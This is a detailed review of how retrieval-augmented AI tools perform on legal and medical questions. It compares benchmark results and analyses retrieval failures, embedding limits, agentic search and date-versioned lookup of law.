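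Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, authoritativeness (the quality of the citations) 40%, and appropriateness (clarity and fitness to send to a client) 10%. Overall, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the specialist legal products. Their advantage was in citations, where they scored six points higher on average, presumably because of their legal databases.

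The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products, and Vals AI suggests that they lost marks by being brief, so their lower score doesn't necessarily mean that they got the law wrong more often. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, the AI products explained the exceptions in detail and scored 80% to 100%, while the lawyers cited the statute and one ruling and scored 18%. On a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California, the lawyers recognised the terms as securities vocabulary and scored 100%. Some AI products took the question to be about real estate, others missed the right provisions, and the products scored between 3% and 80%.

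Some of the report's margins are also hard to reconcile with its totals. The AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. Taken as simple averages, those margins would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but the published totals put it 5 to 9 points ahead. AI leads on both calculations, but the size of its lead is less certain.

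The main weakness was on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these 14 questions were 14 points lower on average, and only ChatGPT was unaffected. Both the tools and the lawyers struggled with the one question that required a survey of all fifty states. Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi gave only an incomplete summary drawn from a secondary source, and ChatGPT and the lawyers reached the right answer without citing adequate authority. The specialist products also cited worse sources than ChatGPT on questions that needed very recent information, because they often search only their own databases while ChatGPT searches the open web. Limiting the search this way excludes unreliable pages but can also miss recent changes in the law.

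The study does not cover the products most American lawyers have access to. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex joined but withdrew its Vincent AI before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before the results appear, so the published average can exclude weak products. It also has a customer relationship with at least one participant.

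It would be tempting to conclude from these scores that legal AI improved from 65% accurate in 2024 to 78% in 2025. The numbers measure different things. Stanford's graders counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement, while the Vals graders awarded partial credit. Consider an answer that reaches the right conclusion with a minor factual error and cites some law that has since been amended. Under the Vals scheme it can earn two points out of three for accuracy, two out of three for authoritativeness and full marks for appropriateness:

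$$0.5\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.4\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.1\times1=0.70$$

That score is one point above the lawyers' average, for an answer that Stanford would have labelled a hallucination. Conversely, a true but partial answer could count as correct at Stanford and lose marks at Vals. The Vals questions were also easier for a search engine because each named the jurisdiction to search.

### Tests published in 2026

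Both large vendors have replaced the products that Stanford tested in 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released the new CoCounsel in August. No test described here covers CoCounsel's general research. The closest is a test that Afane and colleagues, also at Stanford, published in March 2026. It covers one specialised function, the automated survey of all fifty states' laws.

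A test of Westlaw's survey tool and Lexis+ AI used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefit. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor had compiled the answers. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%, and an ordinary RAG system in earlier research got roughly two-thirds right.

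The two products failed in opposite ways. Westlaw found 91% of the provisions that existed but was wrong in half of the cases where it answered yes. On the food stamp question, it wrongly said 20 states had this power, often after finding a statute on deductions for child support. Lexis+ AI was right more often when it answered yes, but it found only 29% of the provisions. When the researchers repeated 24 questions, asking Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of fifty, 12 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The tool probably cuts back on searching or reading when it has more states to cover, which its maker could change without a better model.

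Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped to build, and it scored 83%. Before a model reads a provision, STARA attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent clauses that the provision depends on, which addresses the fault de Martim found in ordinary retrieval. This partly supports the view that similarity search is the problem. However, STARA also uses far more computation, about 3.3 hours for one question across fifty states, so its score can't be attributed to document structure alone.

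The answer key was faulty as well. Of 181 laws that STARA seemed to have made up, 135 were real provisions that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting for these raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not fully rescore the commercial tools, but in a sample of three questions, 3 of 8 apparent false alarms from Lexis+ AI proved correct. Only 5 of 47 from Westlaw did, so a full correction would hardly change Westlaw's score.

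An academic experiment comes closer to changing one component at a time. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) compared eight systems made from four models and two search methods. The search methods were BM25, which matches keywords, and one that compares embeddings. The systems answered 317 questions on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and on a national civil code in French. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

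| Model | GDPR, keywords | GDPR, embeddings | Civil code, keywords | Civil code, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

The error rates in the table do not fall steadily as the models improve, so model quality is not the only factor. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 cut the rate with keyword search, but with embeddings it more than doubled the rate on the civil code and nearly doubled it on the GDPR. Part of the reason may be that GPT-5 made more claims per answer, which gave each answer more chances to contain an error. With keyword search, GPT-5 got a similar share of individual claims wrong on both collections, 1.5% and 1.2%. But 20% of its GDPR answers had at least one fault, compared with 8% of its civil code answers,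 because the GDPR answers contained about 18 claims each and the civil code answers between seven and eight.

Das and colleagues also tried 142 questions that legal experts had written by hand. Those with false premises produced high hallucination rates, whereas the tools in the Stanford study had handled false premises well. The Stanford study's leniency towards refusals may account for some of the difference. Das and colleagues' main set of 317 questions hardly tests for outdated law, since only three depended on place or time.

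The newest results concern general models working as agents. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second Vals AI study, from October 2026, tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026. The models had tools to search the web and a free database of court opinions. Fifteen practising attorneys helped write and review the 413 questions, each with a list of things a correct answer must contain. An answer passed only if it met every item and all its citations checked out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing on 42.9% of the questions, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 40.0%. The weakest model passed on 12.6%.

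This standard is much harsher than partial credit. The lists averaged 9.4 items, so a model that met each item 91% of the time, independently, would pass about 41% of questions. When Drozdov and colleagues gave partial credit instead, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%. But on 29.5% of questions, averaged across the models, the answer missed at least one of the points that the attorneys had rated most important. In a further 4.3% of runs, the answer met every item but failed because a citation was invalid or led to something other than the authority it named. A language model graded the answers, and in a trial it agreed with the majority of three attorneys slightly more often than the attorneys agreed with one another.

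Retrieval made a large difference. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 8.7% of the questions, and every model with tools did better than every model without them. More searching did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged fewer than 12 turns per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged nearly 100 turns and 112 tool calls and passed on 15.5%. According to Drozdov and colleagues, the stronger agents spent their effort reading and verifying authorities, while weaker ones kept running new searches. The models had the most trouble where authorities conflicted or had to be combined, passing on 20.4% of those questions and 29.9% of the rest. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average, with a pass rate of 28.7%, although each question whose answer might change over time stated the date on which its answer had to be correct.

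## Whether the search finds the right material

In the Stanford test, failed searches contributed to hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and Westlaw about equally often. Both products had access, in principle, to every document the questions required, so the searches probably missed sources that were in the collection.

### How a search misses a source it holds

A search can return the wrong source when similar terms have different meanings. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about "moral turpitude". The moral wrong doctrine concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts, but whose conduct would have been immoral even if the facts had been as they believed. Moral turpitude means depraved conduct, for which a person can lose a professional licence or the right to stay in the country. The terms share a word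 and a general subject, which is enough to place their embeddings close together.

Medical searches can also return the wrong material. Kim and colleagues gave their system a patient's question about whether poison ivy is contagious between people. The search returned passages about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and the model described the character. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. The system answered with the length of the flu season, apparently because the search had found historical data on epidemics.

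Sometimes the words of a question don't show what material the user needs. One bar exam question asks whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. The answer depends on the law of negligence, not the procedure for such motions, but Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. Law students learn to identify the legal issue before they look for the rule, and Magesh and colleagues think the tool probably searched before it had identified the issue. A doctor reading a long case history faces a similar problem, because the useful search term is often a diagnosis that the history never names.

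A passage can also score highly while matching only some of a question's conditions. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, describe a system that answers from the guidelines of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in the UK. In their example of a good match, the question concerns a patient who has had symptoms of a deep vein clot for a month. The passage recommends considering dissolving the clot through a catheter when symptoms have lasted less than 14 days. The similarity score is 0.95, although the patient falls outside the limit. This is still the right passage for the question, provided that the model notices the limit. But if another guideline covered late cases, the search might not rank it higher, because the score barely reflects the difference between two weeks and a month.

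### What a single embedding can represent

Most embedding searches compress a whole question, with all its conditions, into one list of numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit on what such a search can return. Take a collection of $n$ documents with embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_n$. Each embedding has $d$ entries and a length of one. Suppose that for every possible set $S$ of $k$ documents there is some question embedding $u_S$, also of length one, that ranks all of $S$ above everything else by a clear gap:

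$$\min_{i\in S} u_S\cdot v_i\;\ge\;\max_{j\notin S} u_S\cdot v_j+2\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

Then the number of entries must satisfy

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

If two questions call for different sets of documents, their embeddings must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, and a sphere in $d$ dimensions has room for only a limited number of points that far apart. Since $n$ documents form $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets of $k$, a system that can return every set needs enough dimensions to hold that many points. With a million documents and $\gamma=0.1$, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, sets of two documents require at least 12 dimensions, sets of 100 at least 425, and sets of 1,000 at least 3,296. Web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096.

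The theorem covers a system that must be able to return every possible combination of documents, with a gap between their scores and those of the rest. No set of users asks for every combination, so the theorem does not show that embeddings fail on ordinary questions. Without the gap, about $2k$ dimensions are enough to return any set of $k$ documents from a collection of any size, although that requires unlimited numerical precision. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, where $n$ is the size of the collection, is both necessary and sufficient for the gap to be about as large as it could be with unlimited dimensions. For sets of ten documents, expanding the collection from a million to a billion raises this number by only about 60%.

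Embedding models do much worse than their number of dimensions allows. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like. Each question, such as "who likes apples?", has two correct documents. The best embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while the keyword method BM25 was close to perfect. On a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model still placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly instead of using a model to produce them from text, 12 dimensions were enough for this version. The models had hundreds or thousands, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the failure.

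Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, trace the problem to how questions are embedded. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the correct documents to calculate a good vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors would have retrieved more than 95% of the correct documents. The encoders that real systems use to embed questions rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. The gains from extra training didn't carry over to new questions. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions often share few words with the documents that answer them, one trained encoder retrieved 98% of the correct documents for its training questions and under 25% for new ones.

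Keyword search is not a general solution either. When Weller and colleagues replaced the terms in the 46 documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by almost 90% and a leading embedding model's fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than any search method on the original version, matching every question correctly when given all 46 documents and 1,000 questions together. No model can read a national law library for each question, but it can read the candidates returned by a search that uses less compute, or rewrite the question before the search begins.

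### Losses at each stage of a medical system

Kim and colleagues, a team led from Yale, did the most detailed study of where grounded medical answers go wrong. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about 200 questions. Half the questions came from real patients using an online consultation service, and half were case descriptions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, each answered every question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers.

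Each question came with a list of statements, almost ten on average, that a complete answer had to contain. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one statement, even partly. This is a stricter test than whether the passage is on the right topic.

| Result of the search (top 16 passages) | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
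| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential statements that the passages supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Results were worse on every measure for the exam-style questions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the questions' dense detail about symptoms and medical history, which fits the view that a search works better when the query focuses on the underlying issue rather than all the details of the case.

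The models then used the passages poorly. A typical set of 16 contained about 3.5 relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of them and 2.6 irrelevant ones. Of the retrieved passages it cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant ones available. For Llama, the figures were 43% and 28%. Llama also took 38% of its references from outside the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not find 77% of those anywhere.

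The models' final answers were slightly worse with retrieval than without it. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of answers that covered every essential statement fell by 2.5 percentage points for both models. The largest of these drops, six points, is only 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about factual accuracy. They agreed much more closely about which passages were relevant, so the study is stronger evidence that the search was poor than that retrieval made the answers worse.

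The table shows how often the answers included an essential statement, depending on what had happened to the evidence for it.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search found it and the model cited it | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| The search found it but the model did not cite it | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
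| The search did not find it | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the evidence made it into the answer and hurt otherwise. The top row probably overstates the benefit, because a model that makes a statement is also more likely to cite a passage for it. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, since the search ran before the model wrote anything. When the search missed the evidence, Llama left out facts that it would have included from prior knowledge without retrieval.

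Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably select better among the passages. But replacing the model would not have changed the 22%, because the system searched with the user's exact question. A different search method might have changed it, but the experts judged only the results from MedCPT, an embedding model for biomedical text and the most common choice in the 29 earlier papers the team reviewed. The researchers also tried BM25 and a newer general embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, but compared the three methods only by the accuracy of the final answers on medical exams, where none was consistently best.

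### Rewriting the question and filtering the results

Kim and colleagues tested two fixes that leave the document collection and the answering model unchanged. The first, query rewriting, uses the model's draft answer as the search query. The second, filtering, uses another model to read each retrieved passage and discard any that look irrelevant.

Rewriting addresses the problem in the plane crash question because a draft answer would probably mention negligence, so the search would look for it. Likewise, a draft that describes an itchy rash would steer a search on poison ivy away from comic books. On one set of exam questions, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%, although the team's own filter, rather than the experts, judged relevance. The method relies on the model producing a draft that roughly resembles the right answer. If the draft names the wrong diagnosis,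 the search may return passages that support it.

When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to filter the search results, it kept only 32% of the relevant passages. Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained on the experts' judgments, kept 66%, and 59% of what it kept was relevant.

The effect on answers is clearest on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Llama scored 67.2% without retrieval and 66.0% with 16 passages from the ordinary search. Filtering raised the score to 72.0%, rewriting to 73.4%, and the two together to 76.2%. The same model answered each time, so the gain of about ten points over ordinary retrieval came from better passages.

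The study's largest reported gain was 12 points, for Llama on another exam set, MedMCQA, but this compares the improved system with no retrieval at all. Ordinary retrieval of 32 passages had already brought nine of those points, so the repairs added about three. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on the harder MedXpertQA, also compared with no retrieval. It gained nothing on the three sets where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. Better search helps most where the model's prior knowledge is weak, but that is also where a draft answer is least reliable as a query.

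### Small, curated collections

Narrowing the collection to one subject, such as clinical guidelines, removes many irrelevant results before the search begins. Kim and colleagues searched about 24 million research articles and all of Wikipedia, among other sources, while the NICE system of Lewis and colleagues searches 300 guidelines. Lewis's team split the guidelines at their headings into 10,195 passages, which kept most recommendations with their context, and then compared several search methods on the same 7,901 questions.

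| Search method | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Best single embedding model | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| That model combined with keywords | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| The combination, plus a reranker | 81.0% | 99.1% |

The reranker reads the question and each candidate passage together instead of comparing two separate embeddings. It ranked the right passage first more often, by 11 percentage points, but hardly changed how often that passage appeared in the top ten. The embedding model beat keyword search here, whereas keyword search did much better on LIMIT. In Das and colleagues' tests on European legal questions, neither method was consistently better.

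The fairest comparison with the Yale-led study is the rate of complete misses. The NICE system failed to find its target in the top ten results for 0.9% of questions, while Kim and colleagues' system found nothing relevant in the top 16 for 31%. But much of that difference may come from the questions. A language model wrote each NICE question while looking at the passage the search would later have to find, and such questions tend to borrow the passage's vocabulary and have their answer in one place. A doctor with a puzzling patient asks without having seen the guideline first, and may need several guidelines to get an answer.

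Seven clinicians also rated the finished answers, and gave the version using GPT-4.1 an average accuracy of 98.7% on 70 questions that the developers had prepared from the guidelines. This is good evidence that a current model can answer reliably when the question matches a guideline and the search finds it. It doesn't show how well the system answers questions that the guidelines don't directly address.

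Legal collections show a similar pattern. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-DC*, built a test from 480 Chinese laws and regulations. Their system keeps whole articles of law available alongside ordinary passages, reranks the results and checks its own answers. It beat existing systems by 1.3% to 5.6%, depending on the measure, but several parts changed at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the search alone. A language model drafted most of the test questions from the documents, and human annotators removed the poor ones. The questions they discarded as trivial included one about when a regulation took effect, although that date can decide whether the regulation applies.

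A tool that searches a narrow collection also answers fewer questions. Magesh and colleagues blame Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers on its limited supply of documents. Curation doesn't guarantee a good answer either, as the New Jersey public defenders found when they tried NotebookLM on a small set of relevant briefs.

### Agents that search again

An agent can recover from a bad first search. If it finds only comic book pages, it can add the word "rash" and try again, and it can split a question with five conditions into five searches. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* goes further, arguing that a fixed search engine has become the bottleneck because a capable model sees only what the engine returns, and that the agent should therefore work directly on the raw documents. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a less radical design, LogicalRAG, in which the agent writes keyword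 queries with logical constraints, much as lawyers have long used "and" and "or" in legal databases. This lets the agent require a condition that an embedding might not capture precisely.

Agents handle questions with many conditions well when the answer is a checkable fact. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) reports a test on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of deliberately obscure questions that an agent must answer from a fixed collection of documents. Weller and colleagues note that questions in the original BrowseComp each combine five or more conditions. The test gave one mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B, six sets of tools for exploring the collection. With the best set, it answered 84% of the questions correctly and needed the fewest steps. Models with such tools also generally beat agents of similar size trained specially for research, which suggests that search tools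 matter as well as a model's skill at searching.

Changing only the search engine inside an agent has had a smaller effect. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes an embedding model trained for agents and compares it with other search models inside three agents. The model beat the next best by about 3.2 points in the developers' own agent and by about two points in the other two, with larger gains on questions that required several steps. Models trained for ordinary RAG did not consistently beat general ones, perhaps because agents phrase queries differently from people. The comparison was between good search engines, so it doesn't show how far an agent can compensate for a bad one.

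Evidence from professional work is harder to interpret. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a clinical agent from their company, TietAI, that searches medical databases and selected websites. It scored 0.627 on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from real conversations with clinicians, compared with 0.481 for GPT-5.4 alone. But the agent runs on Google's Gemini models and adds specialist prompts, drug safety checks and a final review, so the comparison doesn't show how much the search contributed. Passing the agent the whole conversation, instead of only the last message, raised its score by at least five points.

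In law, Drozdov and colleagues measured large gains by comparing agents with models that had no search at all. Those gains show the value of having documents, but searching repeatedly did not reliably help their agents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey from November 2026, similarly concludes that a fixed sequence of steps may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions, and that developers should test when agents decide to stop. An agent can easily tell that something went wrong when it finds comic book pages, but it may see no reason to search again when it finds a well-written source on moral turpitude.

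## Whether legal tools can tell which law applies

A legal search can return a text on the right subject that doesn't govern the case because it is no longer law or applies only in another jurisdiction.

| Why the text does not govern | Where a reader would find that out |
|---|---|
| A later act amended or repealed the provision | The later act |
| A later court overruled the decision, rejecting its rule | The later judgment |
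| A higher court reversed the decision on appeal | The appeal judgment |
| The full court reheard the case and replaced a smaller panel's ruling | The full court's opinion |
| The text belongs to another state, country or statute | The heading, or the name of the court or legislature |
| A lower court wrote the decision, so it does not bind | The rank of the court, which the reader has to know |
| The bill never became law | The legislature's record of the bill |

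Old legal text usually doesn't show that the law has changed, because courts don't edit overruled opinions and a new act doesn't alter existing copies of the old one. A publisher can add a warning at the top of the page, but a retrieval tool may give the model a passage from the middle of the document without that warning. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a public library of AI legislation that guards against this by linking every passage to one edition and showing whether the document is a law, a proposal or a plan.

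Stammbach and colleagues cite an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. They considered giving New Jersey's public defenders a search over all state and federal case law, but decided it would be too unreliable without information on whether each case was still good law. Statutes may change more slowly. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, checked the citations in part of an older benchmark after two years. Only 2.3% no longer matched the current text, but legislators had amended 25% of the cited sections at some point. Very recent amendments will therefore seldom affect a question about today's law, but a question about events long ago is more likely to need a text that has since changed.

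### Overruled rules behind valid citations

Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with *Casey*'s "undue burden" test, which it took from *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a case that was still good law. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* had overruled *Casey* and replaced that test with rational basis review, a much more lenient test that upholds a law if it has a reasonable link to a legitimate purpose. *Dobbs* did not list every opinion that had quoted *Casey*'s test, so an opinion can remain good law while some of its paragraphs describe a rule that no longer applies.

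Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake with better sources. It cited three articles from its publisher's own collection, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Magesh and colleagues found that all three discuss the reversal of *Casey*, so the error came either from how the tool split the articles or from how the model processed them.

A tool can even cite the judgment that abolished the rule it states. When the researchers tested Lexis+ AI, it answered that police may search a car without a warrant for a driver's identification documents, as the court had allowed in *Arturo D.*, and it cited *People v. Lopez*, which overturned *Arturo D.* In another answer, it described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land and cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down. A court normally explains a rule before rejecting it,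 so a passage from early in the opinion may state the old law without the rejection.

The tools also confused courts of different rank. Westlaw's tool reported that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held that using the interest on clients' pooled trust accounts for charity was automatically a "taking" of property. A panel of the court had held that, but the full court then overruled it in a case of the same name. Lexis+ AI called a question of employment law unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit, listing that court's own recent decision beside older lower-court rulings as if they had equal weight. Westlaw's tool also falsely claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

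In numerous answers, Westlaw's tool also stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. One answer concerned the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court that is hearing a claim for a remedy such as an injunction decide related claims for damages too. The tool cited a source for the doctrine, then added an exception with no citation. The wording of the exception appeared only in the search results below the answer, in a Missouri case that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that issue. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing its statements and left out any case with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, the safeguard kept the claims most likely to be false and removed the links a reader could have used to check them.

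Both products sometimes handled changes in the law well. Lexis+ AI corrected a question about a time limit in the False Claims Act by citing the section as Congress had later amended it. When asked about an old test for whether an invention is obvious, Westlaw's tool explained that the Supreme Court had rejected a rigid version of it. These changes were probably easier to find because they are well known and many later documents describe them.

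In the spring of 2024 the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI whether the law in the Fifth Circuit could bar someone under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a gun. It answered yes. According to the article it cited, the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi*, so the graders marked the answer as hallucinated. After the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, the same answer would have been defensible, but the cited article would still have contradicted it.

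### Valid time and transaction time

Under the principle of non-retroactivity, the date of the events normally decides which version of a statute applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes exceptions, such as when a newer provision fills a gap or protects people's rights better. De Martim therefore borrows a distinction from database design between valid time, the period in which a rule has legal effect, and transaction time, the period in which the official record shows a given account of the rule.

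Suppose section 12 of an invented Tenancy Deposits Act limits the deposit a landlord may take. The original act allowed three months' rent from 1 January 2015. An amendment published on 10 March 2022 cut this to two months' rent from 1 July 2022. A second amendment, published on 20 November 2023, cut it to one month's rent and, unusually, covered every deposit taken since 1 January 2023. Each amendment also changed the period recorded for the previous limit, so a database that tracks both when a limit applied and when the record changed needs five entries for the three versions.

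| Limit | Valid for deposits taken | The record showed this |
|---|---|---|
| Three months' rent | From 1 January 2015, with no end date | Until 9 March 2022 |
| Three months' rent | 1 January 2015 to 30 June 2022 | From 10 March 2022 |
| Two months' rent | From 1 July 2022, with no end date | 10 March 2022 to 19 November 2023 |
| Two months' rent | 1 July to 31 December 2022 | From 20 November 2023 |
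| One month's rent | From 1 January 2023, with no end date | From 20 November 2023 |

A tenant now asks whether a landlord broke the law on 1 May 2022 by taking a £2,400 deposit for a flat that cost £1,000 a month. A dated lookup searches today's version of the record for the entry that covers 1 May 2022. The only match sets a limit of three months' rent, so the deposit was lawful.

The three versions of the text differ by a word or two, and a question about £2,400 is no more similar to "three months" than to "two months" or "one month". A similarity search may therefore rank any of them first, and two of the three give the wrong answer. If the collection holds only current law, the search can return only the one-month limit. A careful human could make a mistake here too, because the government had published the two-month limit by 1 May, but it was not yet in force.

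Transaction time matters when we ask what somebody could have known. Suppose the landlord took a deposit of one and a half months' rent on 15 February 2023, and a lawyer confirmed on 1 June that this was lawful. The limit for that deposit was two months' rent in the record as it stood on 1 June, but is one month's rent in today's record. The landlord is now in breach, but the lawyer's advice was right at the time.

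*Rahimi* produces a similar split in case law. American courts generally apply a new Supreme Court reading of the Constitution to earlier events in cases that are still open. In April 2024, a lawyer in the Fifth Circuit had to say that the ban was invalid, but someone who asks today about a gun bought that month should therefore hear that the ban was valid.

### Tests of looking up the version by date

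Cymbler and colleagues tested dated lookup on 209 questions about French tax law. They collected 32,436 versions of tax provisions from the government's database, including 94 versions of the article on tax-exempt income. Their system first picks the five most relevant articles, using both keywords and embeddings. It then looks up the version of each that was in force on the date in the question and gives the model only those versions. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right article and the exact figure.

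Eleven models averaged 3.0% without documents, 2.7% with the current version of the right article, and 98.3% with the dated lookup. The first two scores are low largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped any question that a model answered from memory in a first round, and all but one of the questions whose answer still appeared in the current text. The scores therefore don't show how often such errors happen in practice.

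The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that the models almost always read the right version correctly once they had it. For this kind of question, supplying the right version mattered far more than the choice of model. Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, had the lowest score with dated lookup, at 95.2%, while Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, scored 3.3% with the current text.

The questions also suited the method, since each one stated its date, 84% contained the article number, and every answer was a single figure. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) sets harder questions, in which the model has to apply an old rule to a story. In one, a German police officer suspects a driver of being drunk on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking the judge on duty. German law has allowed this in such cases only since 24 August 2017, so the order was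 unlawful. A language model drafted the questions, and two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 of them and kept 312.

Their system extracts the date from the question and excludes every provision not in force on that date. It then either runs an embedding search on the remaining provisions or lets the model choose sections from the statute's table of contents. The table shows how often each model's conclusion received full marks on the 113 questions that depended on one older provision.

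| Model | No documents | Web search | Dated law, embeddings | Dated law, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |

Retrieval with a date filter beat web search for all three models. Web search did markedly worse on questions set before late 2014 than on later ones, while the date-filtered systems showed no significant gap. Prior and colleagues think this is because web searches tend to return current versions of the law. When they removed the date filter and kept the rest of the system, accuracy fell substantially on the subset of questions they tried.

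The choice of model made a large difference, unlike in the French test. With dated law, DeepSeek v3.2 got half the conclusions right and Claude Opus 4.5 got about four-fifths. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can get a fair number right by guessing. On the stricter measure of fully correct reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4% without documents, 42% with web search and 53% with dated law and embeddings. A model needs the right version of the law to answer questions like these, but it also has to apply that version correctly.

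Both tests leave out the step of deciding which date determines the applicable law, which lawyers often find difficult. A real case file contains many dates, such as when the parties signed a contract, when one of them broke it and when the other sued.

The available figures support de Martim's objection to having a model reconstruct an old version from the amendments. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models produced the exact amended text in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% with a chain of amendments. Requiring an exact match is strict, since a trivial slip in wording presumably counts as a failure, but errors can accumulate as the chain grows.

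*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train search agents to use only the law in force on the relevant date. It also relied on dated texts. Law students identified the provisions that had changed significantly across 13 versions of three Chinese statutes, and the resulting collection records when each provision was in force.

### De Martim's design and its limit

De Martim would build lookup by date into the collection. Its basic entries would be articles, clauses and their successive versions, instead of passages of text. Every amendment, repeal or binding judgment would have its own entry, linked to the version it ended and the version it began. Each version would carry both the period when it was legally in force (valid time) and the period when the database held it as current (transaction time). The model could reach this material only through a fixed set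 of functions.

For the tenancy question, the model would identify section 12 and the date, then call a function that returns the three-month limit, the act that introduced it and the amendment that ended it. If no version had been in force on that date, the function would report that instead of returning the nearest text.

The functions can still allow silent errors. In de Martim's earlier specification, *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025), the function uses the current time if the agent leaves out the date. An agent that omits "1 May 2022" would therefore receive today's limit, along with a valid audit trail.

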